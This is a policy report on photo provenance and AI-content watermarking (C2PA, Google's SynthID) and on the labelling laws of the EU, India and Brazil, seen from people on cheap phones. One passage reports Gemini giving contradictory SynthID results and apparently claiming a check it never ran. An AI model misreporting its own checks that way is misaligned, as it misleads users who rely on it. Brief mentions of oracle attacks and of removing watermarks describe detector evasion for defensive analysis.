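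Other institutions might want the same advantage. In August 2026 Ousmane Gaoual Diallo, Guinea's transport minister and a former government spokesman, complained of "fabricated images" on social media, according to Africa Guinee's *« Des images fabriquées »*. Diallo didn't identify a particular image, but the complaint may well be fair, since deepfakes of Guinean politicians had already circulated. Still, if a government adopted the embassy's scheme, officials could use a checking page to support their denials, and the people who photographed them would have no similar way to show that their pictures were real.

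Soft binding is not inherently limited to institutions. In one of C2PA's examples, a group of news organisations maintains the store that holds a citizen journalist's record. Someone would have to pay for a similar store for Guinean journalists and keep it running for years, because an identifier is useless once its store is gone. The journalists would also need an app that adds the watermark on cheap phones.

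The watermark could harm a witness in danger. When WhatsApp strips the record from her photo, it removes details that might identify her, and a soft binding such as a watermark lets anyone bring them back. C2PA warns that a lookup could retrieve an earlier manifest containing information that someone has since removed. It recommends that soft bindings be optional, and that people be able to delete their records from a store or decide which ones the public can search. The embassy doesn't have this problem because it wants everyone to know who published its photos.

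### If browsers and social networks did the checking

Guinard concedes that saving and uploading a photo is "not the best user experience", but says these steps would disappear if browsers, phones and social networks supported C2PA and watermark recovery themselves. That would save Guineans money as well as time. If 100,000 people each checked the same photo by hand, they would use 500 GB of data in total, which would cost about $1,000 at Guinea's average price, whereas Facebook could check it once for everyone.

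Support has grown since the interview, but mostly elsewhere. Google Messages can show credentials in its own chats, and the audits of public platforms found more AI labels in 2026 than in 2025. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes a public list of approved products, including tools that read credentials. None of this gives a Guinean looking at an embassy photo in the Facebook app a way to fetch its lost manifest. Software also has to do more to recover a record through a watermark than to read one already in the file.

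From January 2027, California will require large platforms to keep provenance data where feasible. This could help abroad if Facebook changed its systems everywhere, though it doesn't have to. Even then, someone would have to connect Facebook to the stores that hold the manifests. Version 2.2 of the C2PA standard makes this easier by giving checkers a common way to query different companies' stores.

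Automatic checking would create a privacy problem, because a browser that looked up every watermark it found would give the stores a running list of the pictures each person viewed. C2PA recommends reading the watermark on the user's device so that the photo never leaves it, but the store would still receive the identifier. C2PA also recommends telling people before a lookup and perhaps asking their permission, which would restore one of the steps that automatic checking would remove.

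## SynthID and who can check for it

The embassy in Conakry could watermark only its own photos, but a company that runs an AI generator can watermark everything the generator makes. The best-known watermark of this kind is Google DeepMind's SynthID.

A SynthID watermark suits people with cheap phones because it doesn't depend on the phone and, unlike a manifest, may survive being sent over WhatsApp. But it only helps if the forger used a generator that adds the watermark and the receiver has a way to read it. SynthID can expose an AI-made picture of a collapsed bridge, but it can't help someone prove that their photograph of one is real.

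### How the mark gets into a picture

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for images. One neural network, the encoder, adds the watermark to finished pictures, so Google can use it with any image model. Another, the decoder, gives each picture a score, and any score above a fixed threshold counts as a watermark.

The two networks learn together. The encoder marks a picture, software distorts it at random, and the decoder has to tell it from an unmarked picture with the same distortion. Training looks for the networks that minimise the average of

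ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*f*(*x*))), +1) + ℓ(*g*(*τ*(*x*)), −1), subject to *d*(*x*, *f*(*x*)) ≤ δ.

Here *x* is a picture, *f* the encoder, *g* the decoder, *τ* the distortion and ℓ the penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises missed marks and the second penalises false alarms. The function *d* measures how different two pictures look, so δ limits how visible the mark can be. A larger δ would make the mark better able to survive distortion but easier to see.

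To test whether the watermark was visible, Google had team members compare marked and unmarked versions of images side by side. The goal was for them to do little better than chance at picking the marked one. The encoder adapts the pattern to each image, which makes it harder for a forger to copy a mark from an AI image onto a real photo.

Logos, sparse drawings and nearly blank images are hard to watermark because small changes show up on them. Gowal and colleagues note that a company can choose not to mark such images. This could matter for fake visa notices, which might worry families in Guinea. A notice is mostly white space and text, so even a generator that reliably marks photos might give it a weak mark or none.

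Google has published less about video and sound. In *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, Rijo (2026) reports that the mark is in the pixels of a video and in the frequencies of a sound recording. Google's detector can show which segments of a clip are marked, which would help if someone inserted an AI-made sentence into a genuine speech.

### What compression does to it

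Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a variant that Google offers to partner companies. They resized 10,000 photos from ImageNet, a standard research collection, to 512 by 512 pixels and applied 30 kinds of everyday changes, such as crops, rotations, filters and added text. They set the detection threshold to allow about one false alarm per 1,000 unmarked photos, then counted how many marked photos the detector caught. Among the competing methods, Meta's Watermark Anything performed best overall.

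| Change to the photo | SynthID-O | Watermark Anything |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None except resizing | 100% | 100% |
| All 30 kinds, at random strength | 99.98% | 90.62% |
| All 30 kinds, at full strength | 99.72% | 83.37% |
| Loss of quality, at full strength | 99.99% | 99.38% |
| Combined changes, at full strength | 98.06% | 55.96% |

The quality row is the most encouraging for messaging apps because it presumably includes the kind of compression they use. But Google ran this test on its own product and gave no separate figure for compression. No published test appears to cover WhatsApp or any other messaging app.

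The mark probably survives one trip through WhatsApp, because even the app's smaller copies are much larger than the photos in Google's test. A picture that has been shared widely for a week is a harder case, because people may have cropped it, added a caption, taken a screenshot and sent it again. The last row of the table is the closest match to this, and it is SynthID-O's weakest result. If each round of handling independently destroyed 2% of the marks, about 90% would remain after five rounds.

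A fact-checking group could easily test whether the mark survives forwarding by sending 100 marked images through a chain of five chats. If the detector still found the mark in all 100, the group could be 95% confident that the true failure rate was below about 3%. Video and voice messages need this test even more, because Google doesn't appear to have published comparable figures for them.

The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, saw the detector miss a Google-made image after someone photographed it on a screen. People sometimes share pictures this way, for instance from a computer or a friend's phone.

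The mark can also carry a message, such as which company's generator made the picture, but the message is more fragile than the mark itself. Under combined changes at full strength, SynthID-O's decoder read 89.46% of the message bits correctly, or about 14 errors in a message of 136 bits. Error-correcting codes can repair some of these errors, but a checker might still be sure that a picture carries SynthID without being sure which company's generator made it.

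All these figures are for accidental damage. Someone who wants to remove the mark can run the picture through another AI model that redraws it, and the EBU notes that people have built tools that claim to remove SynthID. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. A forger can also avoid the mark by using a generator that doesn't add it.

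### Which generators add it

Google adds SynthID to all the images its AI makes. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that images from ChatGPT and its other tools would carry SynthID as well as a C2PA manifest. Supported audio has carried SynthID since 31 July. Older OpenAI images, which are still in circulation, don't have it.

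| Maker of the generator | Hidden mark in late 2026 | Where people can check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google | SynthID | SynthID Detector, Gemini, Search, Chrome |
| OpenAI | SynthID | SynthID Detector, OpenAI's own tool |
| Nvidia and Kakao | SynthID | SynthID Detector |
| Apple | SynthID, announced | SynthID Detector, "soon" |
| Meta | Its own, called Content Seal | Meta's own tool |
| ByteDance, owner of TikTok | Its own | TikTok's preview tool |
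| Developers of open-weight models | Often none, or one the user can turn off | Usually nowhere |

The gap at Meta affects WhatsApp users most, because the easiest image generator for them to reach is Meta's own assistant inside the app. If someone makes a fake with it, Google's detector won't find SynthID in the picture, so a friend who wants to check it would have to know about Meta's tool as well. According to the EBU, a Reuters analysis in July found that this tool missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could destroy the signal.

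Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer. Its developer may include watermarking code, but a user can usually delete it, particularly if the mark is added after the picture is finished, as SynthID's is. Publishing the encoder or decoder would also help people who want to defeat the mark. Gowal and colleagues list security for open models among the problems they still have to solve.

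Voice cloning is probably the largest gap. None of the companies on Google's list specialises in it, and people can download free cloning models that need only a short recording of the target. A fake voice message from a politician is a small file, costs almost nothing to send and reaches people who can't read. It also lacks visual details, such as hands or street signs, that people could check for signs of fakery. SynthID can identify a message made with Google's or OpenAI's audio tools, but forgers can use many others.

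### What the two results mean

Google's detector gives one of two results, according to Rijo. "Watermark detected" means an AI model that uses SynthID probably made or edited the file. "Watermark not detected" means the detector found no confident signal, which doesn't rule out AI.

A missing SynthID mark can tell people very little, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose fact-checkers in one country receive 1,000 suspicious pictures, 300 of them made by AI. If half of the 300 came from generators that add SynthID, and 90% of the marks survived, the detector would flag 135. Of the 865 pictures left, 165 would still be AI-made, or 19%, compared with 30% before the check. If forgers learned to avoid marked generators, and only 30 of the 300 carried SynthID, the detector would flag 27. AI would then have made 28% of the rest, so a missing mark would be almost worthless as evidence.

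A positive result is much stronger evidence than a negative one, but it can still mislead. Google says false alarms are very rare. At the rate in Gowal and colleagues' test, a million checks of unmarked files would produce about 1,000 false alarms. Google may well use a stricter threshold for its public detector, but it hasn't published that detector's false alarm rate.

A real photo with one small AI edit could also get the same answer as one generated entirely by AI. In its 2025 announcement, *SynthID Detector*, Google promised that the tool would indicate which areas of an image were most likely to carry the mark. Rijo describes the public version as reporting only whether an image carries the mark. Showing the marked areas would help people with genuine photos, especially once Apple adds SynthID to pictures that iPhone owners have edited with AI.

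### How people get to the detector

Until October 2026, Google's *SynthID Detector & Backstory onboarding form*, updated in June, restricted the full detector to active journalists and verification specialists. They had to apply from a work email address linked to a Google account, and Google told them not to use Gmail or Yahoo addresses. A reporter at a large Indian newspaper could easily meet these conditions, but they excluded a freelancer in Dhaka or a community radio station in eastern Congo with only a free email account.

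Everyone else could check in the Gemini app, Google Search and Chrome. By May 2026 people had used the check in the Gemini app 50 million times, according to Google figures that Rijo cites. Google had by then marked more than 100 billion images and videos, or about 2,000 for every check. Use has grown since. *Google's AI content detector now available to the public* (Kitson, 2026) reports more than a million requests a day across the three products.

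In early October, Google opened the detector to everyone. Kohli (2026) announced this for Google DeepMind in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, and Kitson quotes its description of the detector as available "globally in English". The detector accepts 20 file formats, including the JPEG and MP4 files that people save from chats.

The detector probably works on a cheap phone, although nobody seems to have published a test. The user uploads the file to a website, so the phone needs only a browser and a connection. At Guinea's average price for data, uploading a 200 KB picture from WhatsApp would cost a small fraction of a cent, and a 50 MB video about 11 cents.

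People have to sign in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account to check a file. Simons (2026), in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*, objected to this and asked Google for another way in, but Google confirmed there was none. In these regions the rule may exclude fewer people than it seems to, because most owners of Android phones already have a Google account. But having to sign in may deter someone who wants to check a video of soldiers shooting a prisoner. Google deletes the upload once the result is ready but keeps a fingerprint of the file for 24 hours.

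Some of these restrictions have a security reason. Young and colleagues at Microsoft warn that a public detector invites "oracle attacks", in which a forger alters a marked picture a little, uploads it, and repeats until the detector no longer finds the mark. Sign-in, daily limits and Google's ban on bulk checking by software all slow such attacks, but they also make the detector less useful to a group that runs a WhatsApp tip line, a number to which readers forward suspicious pictures. OpenAI has let developers connect its checker to their own software since July, but it covers only OpenAI's content, and the EBU found that it couldn't check video.

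Language may be a bigger obstacle than cost. Someone who doesn't read English can learn to recognise the two short English answers, but may miss the warning in the surrounding text that an unmarked file may still be AI-made. The same text includes a request to upload the best-quality copy available, but someone at the end of a forwarding chain has only a compressed one.

Some local media have passed on the warning. In the headline of *Google Opens SynthID Detector Globally*, Whitehead (2026) told African readers that the tool detects only certain watermarks. In Brazil, Leme (2026) presented it in the headline of *A ferramenta gratuita do Google para você não cair em conteúdo falso* as a free way to avoid falling for fake AI content. A reader who saw only the Brazilian headline could easily take "not detected" to mean "real".

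### One image and three answers

The Gemini app is easier to access than the detector and can answer in many languages. But Simons notes that it finds only Google's own marks, so it would find none in a picture from ChatGPT. Users also get the detector's result through a chatbot, and in January 2026 journalists found that this can go badly wrong.

The White House posted an image of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest, less than an hour after the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. The Intercept's *Google's AI Detection Tool Can't Decide if Its Own AI Made Doctored* (2026) describes a test in which the outlet's journalists uploaded the White House image, a cropped and re-encoded copy, and Noem's version to Gemini and asked whether SynthID was present.

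Gemini answered that Google's AI had probably made or changed all or part of the first two, and The Intercept published a story on that basis. A few hours later Google said it couldn't reproduce the result, so the journalists asked again. This time Gemini didn't mention SynthID, called the White House image an authentic photograph and described the crying woman as stoic. Less than an hour later, it reported that a SynthID check showed the image was not made with Google's AI, and Google never explained why the answers differed.

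The second answer looks like a failure of the chatbot, which apparently never ran the detector. The public detector avoids that problem because it doesn't involve the chatbot. The first and third answers are harder to explain, because Gemini either reported a mark that wasn't there or later missed a real one, and nobody outside Google could tell which. Anyone who relies on Gemini for this should ask more than once and check that the answer mentions SynthID, although consistent answers could still be wrong.

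The journalists could tell the image was false without SynthID because they had Noem's version, and Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who had been there, said she wasn't crying. People in a WhatsApp group usually have only one picture, so a wrong answer from Gemini would do them more harm.

### Where the mark settles a question

SynthID did better with a picture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, under arrest and flanked by federal agents. The Intercept cites the case as a success because the detector identified the picture as AI-made. But that result didn't show whether the arrest had happened. US forces really did capture Maduro that month, so a Venezuelan who concluded from the fake photo that the news was also fake would have been wrong.

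The check worked because whoever made the picture had used a generator that adds a mark. Two invented cases show how easily it can fail to help. A fact-checker in Dhaka receives a voice message in which a candidate seems to withdraw from an election. If the forger used a free voice-cloning model without a mark, the detector finds nothing, and the fact-checker has to call the candidate or a forensic expert. In Lagos, a colleague receives a four-year-old photo of a flooded market with a caption claiming the flood happened this morning. The detector again finds nothing, correctly, because the photo was made without AI. An image search would probably have exposed the false caption in a minute.

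SynthID is most useful as a quick first check on a picture that looks AI-made. A positive result can save a small newsroom hours of work, but after a negative one the newsroom should continue its other checks largely as planned.

### Europe's marking duty

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to mark generated images, video, sound and text in a form that software can detect. The marks must be effective, robust and compatible with other systems as far as technically feasible. Companies that ignore the rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

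The law is narrower than the EBU's summary of it, in which all AI-generated or modified content must be labelled. Tools that only assist with standard editing don't have to mark their output. A separate rule requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes they publish. The Commission had proposed a grace period for generators already on the market, so some older products may not mark their output yet.

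The Commission's first draft of a voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, asked companies to combine several kinds of mark, such as signed metadata and a hidden watermark, and to give people a free way to check for them. The draft favours the approach OpenAI took in May, when it added SynthID to images that already had manifests.

The Act's general exemption for open-source software doesn't cover this duty, so developers who offer open generators in Europe have to mark their output too. But in practice, European regulators can't reach a forger in Karachi or São Paulo who downloads such a model and removes the marking step.

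No European rule obliges a company to mark pictures that people make and share entirely outside the EU, so whether those pictures are marked depends on how each company complies. Google was marking all its AI images long before the duty began. OpenAI mentioned no regional limit when it announced marking for images and audio, so a picture made with ChatGPT in Nairobi should carry SynthID. On 5 October, OpenAI extended its marking to text, but only in the EU, to comply with the Act.

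OpenAI could in principle limit image marks to Europe too, but it has little reason to. Running one system is simpler than running two. The Act can also cover foreign companies when people in the EU use the output, and a picture made in Lagos may reach Lisbon within an hour.

European rules may also affect who can read the detector's results. If they push Google to translate the detector, the first new languages would probably include French, Spanish and Portuguese, which would help people in Guinea, Colombia and Brazil. Google would need some other reason to add Bengali, Hausa and Swahili.

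## India's law on labelling AI-made media

India's rules on AI-made media took effect on 20 February 2026. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) published them on 10 February as an amendment to the IT Rules of 2021, which cover social networks, messaging apps and other online services.

The rules work through a legal protection called safe harbour. Under Section 79 of India's IT Act, a company that carries other people's content (an "intermediary") isn't liable for that content as long as it exercises due diligence. The IT Rules set out what due diligence involves, which now includes duties on AI-made media. A platform that neglects these duties risks being held liable for what its users post. In *New deepfake rules tighten platform liability* (Padmanabhan, 2026), lawyers point out that the amendment doesn't create a separate deepfake offence, so people who make fakes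 face only the laws that already existed.

### What counts as synthetic

The rules apply to "synthetically generated information". *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) quotes the definition, which covers sound, pictures or video that someone has created or altered with a computer, that appears real, and that shows a person or event in a way viewers are likely to mistake for a real one. The October 2025 draft (Government of India, *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2025*, 2025) covered "information" of any kind, so it could have applied to text as well.

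The definition doesn't require AI, so a realistic fake made by hand in a photo editor also counts. The rules exempt good-faith editing that doesn't materially change the content, ordinary documents that aren't false, and changes that make content clearer or more accessible. The ministry's FAQ, MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, lists cropping, compression, noise reduction and the blurring of faces or number plates among the exempt edits. A photo therefore doesn't become synthetic when WhatsApp compresses it or when a witness blurs bystanders' faces.

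| Example | Synthetic under the rules? |
| --- | --- |
| Realistic AI image of a collapsed bridge | Yes |
| Cloned voice of a candidate | Yes |
| AI cartoon of a collapsed bridge | No, because nobody would take it for real |
| Real photo of the bridge, compressed by WhatsApp | No |
| Four-year-old flood photo with a false caption | No, because nobody altered the photo |
| Real photo of the bridge, sharpened with AI | Probably not, if the sharpening doesn't mislead |

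*India Bets on AI Detection. Every Regulator Should Watch What Happens Next* (Alimardani, Castellanos and Santos, 2026) describes a blurry video from Tehran of a protester facing security forces. Somebody sharpened the image with AI, and the Iranian government cited the traces of AI to dismiss a real event as fabricated. India's definition would probably exempt the sharpened image, but software that looks for signs of AI can't determine whether an edit was made in good faith.

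### Which fakes to block and which to label

A company whose tool can make synthetic media has to block some of it and label the rest. The categories to block, as quoted by Nanda, include sexual images of children, intimate images shared without consent, false documents, material on making weapons, and false depictions of a person or event that are likely to deceive.

An AI tool should therefore refuse to make a convincing fake of a bridge collapse, rather than label it. A news programme's AI reconstruction of a real collapse is allowed if it is labelled. As a result, labels will mostly appear on media that wasn't meant to deceive anyone.

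The October draft required the visible label to cover at least 10% of a picture. On a 1,600 by 1,200 pixel photo, that would be a strip 120 pixels high across the full width. The final rules only require the label to be prominent. The change probably does viewers little harm, since a forger could crop off the strip in seconds. Under the draft, honest users would have lost a tenth of every picture they labelled.

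Labelled media must also carry permanent metadata or another technical sign of provenance, including a unique identifier, "to the extent technically feasible". The identifier points to the company's system that made or altered the file. Because the wording allows methods other than metadata, a watermark such as SynthID could presumably meet the requirement, and would be more likely than metadata to survive being sent through WhatsApp.

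The law bars companies from letting users remove the label, metadata or identifier. MeitY gives "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" as examples of options that a tool can't offer. Read broadly, the ban could also apply to WhatsApp, which discards metadata from every photo it compresses. But the ban is one of the duties for services that help people make or spread synthetic media, and a regulator might reasonably treat ordinary compression differently from a button for hiding AI use.

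### What large platforms have to check

Platforms with more than five million users in India have further duties, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a page on a government-run information portal. Before a post appears, the platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetic. It must then check the answer with automated tools or other technical measures. If either the answer or the check shows that the content is synthetic, the platform must add a prominent label.

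The most unusual part of India's law is that platforms must also verify users' statements about whether a file is AI-made. This means they have to judge files that arrive with no mark, whereas California and the EU mostly rely on AI companies to mark their output.

The rules also shortened the deadlines for removing content:

| What starts the clock | Old deadline | New deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
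| Court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Complaint about nudity, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Other complaints that ask for removal on certain listed grounds | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

A police officer who sends a notice must hold at least the rank of deputy inspector general. An ordinary complaint doesn't trigger the three-hour deadline, although *Information Technology Act, 2000*, from the legal news site Supreme Today, reports that it does. *Summary Note* (2026), from the law firm Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas, points out that the shorter deadlines weren't in the October draft, so nobody could comment on them, and that they apply to all content, whether or not AI made it.

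The two-hour deadline could do more harm to genuine footage than the three-hour one, because a complaint can trigger it without a court or an official. Suppose someone films a local politician taking a bribe and posts the video, and the politician complains that it is a deepfake impersonating him. The platform then has two hours to decide whether he is lying, which few moderators could do for a compressed clip in Bhojpuri.

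### WhatsApp, phone makers and AI companies

How far the rules cover private WhatsApp chats is open to interpretation. WhatsApp has far more than five million Indian users, and Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, lists messaging services among the businesses affected, though that is its own classification. The duty to ask users and check their answers applies before they "display, upload or publish" something. This clearly covers a post in a public WhatsApp channel, but a photo sent to a brother is technically uploaded and hardly published.

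Encryption makes the broad reading hard to apply. WhatsApp could ask senders to declare whether a picture or video is AI-made, but it could check their answers only by running a detector on their phones, which would be slow on cheap ones. WhatsApp also can't search private chats for a picture that an official wants removed, though it can delete a channel post or close an account. The law is easier to apply to Meta's image generator inside WhatsApp, because the duties on tools should cover the pictures it makes, wherever people send them.

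The duties fall on intermediaries, and a company isn't one merely because it makes phones. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* gives the legal definition of an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or sends electronic records for somebody else, or provides a service related to those records. A phone maker that runs an online AI editor might therefore be an intermediary for that service. But unlike California's law, the rules set no requirements for cameras.

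The rules apply less clearly to AI developers. IT for Change, an Indian non-profit, warned that a similar rule in the draft could be read to include services that generate text and images. Cyril Amarchand Mangaldas finds it unclear whether the final rules cover large language models. Supratim Chakraborty, a lawyer quoted by Supreme Today, calls the definition of an intermediary "convoluted" and wants a separate category for AI businesses. Companies such as Google and OpenAI, which have millions of Indian users and reputations to protect, will probably comply without waiting for a court to decide. If a forger runs an open-weight model on a laptop, no intermediary is involved until the forger posts the result.

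### WITNESS's objections

WITNESS welcomed several changes to the draft, including the exemptions for routine editing and the removal of the 10% label. Its main criticisms are in *India's Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation*.

It first objects that the rules name no open standard, neither C2PA nor any alternative, so each company can invent its own metadata format. If ten companies each used a different format, a checker would need ten readers, and a label added in India might be unreadable in Kenya. California avoids this by requiring widely adopted specifications, without mandating a particular one.

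The metadata doesn't have to be signed either. The rules forbid companies from removing an identifier, but without a signature nobody can tell whether someone has altered it. A forger could copy an AI tool's identifier into a genuine photo to make it appear AI-made. WITNESS would also like the record to describe what AI did to a file. Under the Indian rules, very different uses of AI could get the same kind of identifier. According to MeitY, subtitles are exempt, so this objection matters more for edits that fall between subtitling and inventing a scene.

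WITNESS's strongest objection concerns liability. Alimardani and colleagues, who work there, argue that a platform may lose its safe harbour if it leaves up a fake but faces no penalty if it removes a real video. An example with invented numbers shows how this could affect the automated checks. Suppose users post a million files a day and declare them all real, but 20,000 are synthetic. A detector that catches 90% of synthetic files and wrongly flags 5% of real ones will flag 18,000 fakes and 49,000 real files, so nearly three-quarters of the flagged files will be real. A more cautious setting might catch 70% of the fakes and wrongly flag 1% of real files, for 14,000 fakes and 9,800 real files. The second setting is much better for users, but a platform that worries only about its own liability would choose the first.

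Two details weaken the argument a little. The rules treat a platform as careless if it *knowingly* permits unlawful synthetic media or fails to act on it, so it shouldn't lose safe harbour over a detector's error. A false result from the check would also often lead to a label rather than removal. But an "AI-generated" label on a witness's real video of a police beating may discredit it more than removal would, because people will still see the video and have a reason to disbelieve it.

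WITNESS also objects that users whose posts are removed get no notice and no appeal. This is partly out of date or overstated. The 2021 rules already require large platforms to notify users, with reasons, when they remove certain content on their own initiative. India also has a central appeals forum for users unhappy with a platform's answer to a complaint, as the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told parliament in August. But a platform may take seven days to answer a complaint, and the forum aims to decide within 30 days, so an appeal could take more than five weeks, by which time it would be almost useless for a video of a protest.

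A separate provision lets a platform reveal a user's identity to someone who complains as the victim of a violation. Nanda objects that no judge has to approve this. Vikaspedia describes it as subject to due process and legal requirements, and the rule refers to "applicable law", so whether a user is identified would depend on how cautious the platform is. The provision adds to the risk that metadata already creates for anonymous witnesses.

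### The case for the rules

The government's main argument for a shorter limit is that a deepfake can reach millions of people within a day and a half, so removal under the old 36-hour limit often came too late. A senior official told reporters, according to Supreme Today, that platforms "have demonstrated the capacity to act within minutes". Platforms can remove a video that quickly, but working out whether a disputed video is genuine takes longer, and a small platform may have no staff on duty overnight to do it.

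The same official dismissed fears of censorship, saying government requests account for less than 1% or 2% of all removals. Platforms delete so much spam that this percentage is a poor measure of how many political posts officials have had removed. If a platform took down ten million posts in a month, 1% would be 100,000.

The case for fast removal is much stronger for sexual deepfakes. A woman whose face someone has put into a pornographic video suffers more with every view, and she can usually say with certainty that the video is false. WITNESS accepts that fast removal is justified here, but it also wants rules on the tools that make such images.

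Industry was less hostile to the final rules than to the draft. Ashish Aggarwal of Nasscom, the trade body for India's technology companies, called it a victory that the 10% label was dropped and described the final rules as "fairly balanced". He argued that tight deadlines make sense when AI can produce harmful content in seconds and software does most of the filtering. Rutuja Pol of the law firm Ikigai Law complained that companies had only ten days to change their systems. Six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected a passage that cited India's code of criminal procedure instead of the penal code.

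### What has happened since February

Some newspapers still described the rules as proposals in August. In *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, published in The Pioneer on 7 August, Singh (2026) wrongly reported that the ministry had "suggested" the changes. Prasada had told parliament a day earlier that the new deadlines already applied, according to IANS's *Govt strengthens framework to curb AI‑generated deepfakes; mandates faster takedown* (2026).

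The confusion may come from a second amendment, which really was a draft. MeitY's *Inviting feedback comments of stakeholders* (2026) asked for comments by 14 April on a plan to strengthen companies' compliance with the ministry's advisories and directions. According to the law firm IndiaLaw's page *Tightening the Safe Harbour*, the plan would also require continuous labels, presumably ones that stay on screen throughout a video. Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026) reported on 22 August that the ministry might bring the part about advisories into force separately. Companies that ignored an advisory would then risk legal action.

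Prasada's answer listed duties and research projects, including a system for detecting cloned voices in real time, but gave no figures for how many files platforms had labelled or how often their checks were wrong. The nearest evidence is Indicator's audit from March 2026, the month after the rules took effect. It didn't test compliance with India's rules, but platforms that missed so many marked files are unlikely to do well on unmarked ones.

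A useful audit in India would post two sets of files from Indian accounts. The first would contain AI-made images and videos, some with their marks removed, to measure how many fakes go unlabelled. The second would contain real footage from cheap phones, including clips already sent through WhatsApp, to measure how many witnesses have their footage wrongly labelled as AI-made. Indicator's audits didn't include a set like the second.

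Removals are better documented. In *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'*, a report for the news site Newslaundry, Singh (2026) found officials using Section 79(3)(b) of the IT Act to make Meta and X take down posts, with little transparency or legal recourse for users. Many of the takedown notices go through Sahyog, a portal run by a home ministry cybercrime centre. The report covers removals in general, so it doesn't show that officials have used the AI rules to suppress real footage. But these notices carry the same three-hour deadline, which gives platforms little time to question them.

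In October a high court held that telling affected users about a removal is essential to natural justice, although the rules don't require it, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). On 2 December the newspaper reported that MeitY had advised platforms to pass government takedown notices on to the people affected, stating the action and the alleged violation (*Tell users about takedown notices*). The advice doesn't cover blocking orders under Section 69A, the other main legal route for takedowns, which permits blocking only on specified grounds (Hindustan Times, *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained*, 2026).

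During protests in October, the IT ministry also urged platforms to act quickly on misleading content and to add labels and context, according to Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026). The ministry feared that unlawful posts could incite violence, Business Standard reported in *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026). Later that month, the broadcasting ministry advised television channels to use AI only as an assistant, according to The Indian Awaaz's *I&B Ministry Advises TV Channels to Exercise Caution in AI Use* (2026).

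In November a similar advisory went to streaming services and news sites. It covered nine areas, including AI-generated content and the time-stamping of visuals, according to Hindustan Times' *Centre asks OTT platforms, news sites to time-stamp visuals* (2026). Time-stamps address a gap in the February rules, which don't cover real footage of an old event presented as new. However, a date on the screen is only as reliable as the publisher who adds it, and it doesn't help with clips that never appear on a news site.

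### Pakistan and Bangladesh

India's neighbours have mostly regulated what people post. Pakistan amended its cybercrime law in January 2025 so that people who knowingly spread false information likely to cause fear or unrest can be jailed for up to three years. Provenance records cannot settle whether a claim is false, so a witness depends on the authorities accepting her account. In May 2025, Bangladesh's interim government replaced the Cyber Security Act with a more liberal ordinance that dropped several speech offences and covered crimes committed with AI. India's rules go further than either country's in requiring companies to label AI media. WITNESS notes that other countries often treat India's IT rules as a model, so they could also copy the rules' lack of a technical standard.

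### What the law adds on a cheap phone

A man in Bihar receives a picture of a collapsed bridge in a family WhatsApp group. If it came from an AI tool that follows the rules, it may have a visible label drawn into it. This label is the most useful thing the law gives him, because it survives compression and he can see it without an account or extra data. It doesn't help if someone has cropped it out or he can't read the language.

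A hidden mark helps him much less, because WhatsApp strips metadata and a watermark is useful only if he picks the right company's checker. If the forger used a tool that adds no mark, the man is no better off than he was before February, though he can get help from groups such as India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit, which examines clips that people send it over WhatsApp.

The woman who photographed the real bridge gets no new way to prove that her photo is genuine, because the rules don't require her phone to sign it. If she posts the photo publicly, she has to declare that it isn't synthetic, but a forger can make the same declaration. She also faces a new risk that a detector will wrongly flag her photo as synthetic. Detectors tend to do worst on noisy, low-resolution photos from cheap phones, which the camera software has heavily processed and which may have been compressed twice. She should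 keep the original on her phone, since it is her best evidence if she has to complain.

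## Brazil's 2026 election under a labelling rule

India doesn't appear to have published figures on how well its labelling rules work. Brazil also had labelling rules for its October 2026 general election, and the fact-checking agency Lupa counted how many AI-made posts carried a label. Brazilians voted on 4 October, then again on 25 October in a presidential runoff between the incumbent, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, and Flávio Bolsonaro, a son of the former president Jair Bolsonaro.

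The Superior Electoral Court (TSE) writes the rules for Brazilian elections and judges campaign disputes. It set its first detailed rules on AI in 2024 and added to them in March 2026 with *Resolução Nº 23.755*.

### What campaigns had to do

Whoever is responsible for campaign material made or altered with AI must tell voters so, explicitly and prominently, and name the technology. Audio recordings need a notice at the start, still images need a label on the picture, videos need both, and printed material needs a notice on every page.

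For images, the rule uses the Portuguese words for "label (watermark)", meaning a mark that people can see, unlike SynthID's hidden watermarks. *Resolução 23.755/2026 do TSE e a propaganda eleitoral na internet* (Boselli, Nóbrega and colleagues, 2026), a legal analysis from three Brazilian civil-society groups, gives a watermark as one example of such a label. Neither the 2024 labelling rule nor the 2026 additions require a hidden watermark, a C2PA manifest or any other mark that software can read.

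As in India, a visible label can survive WhatsApp's compression but can be cropped out. A spoken notice at the start of a recording can be lost too, since anyone can extract ten seconds from the middle.

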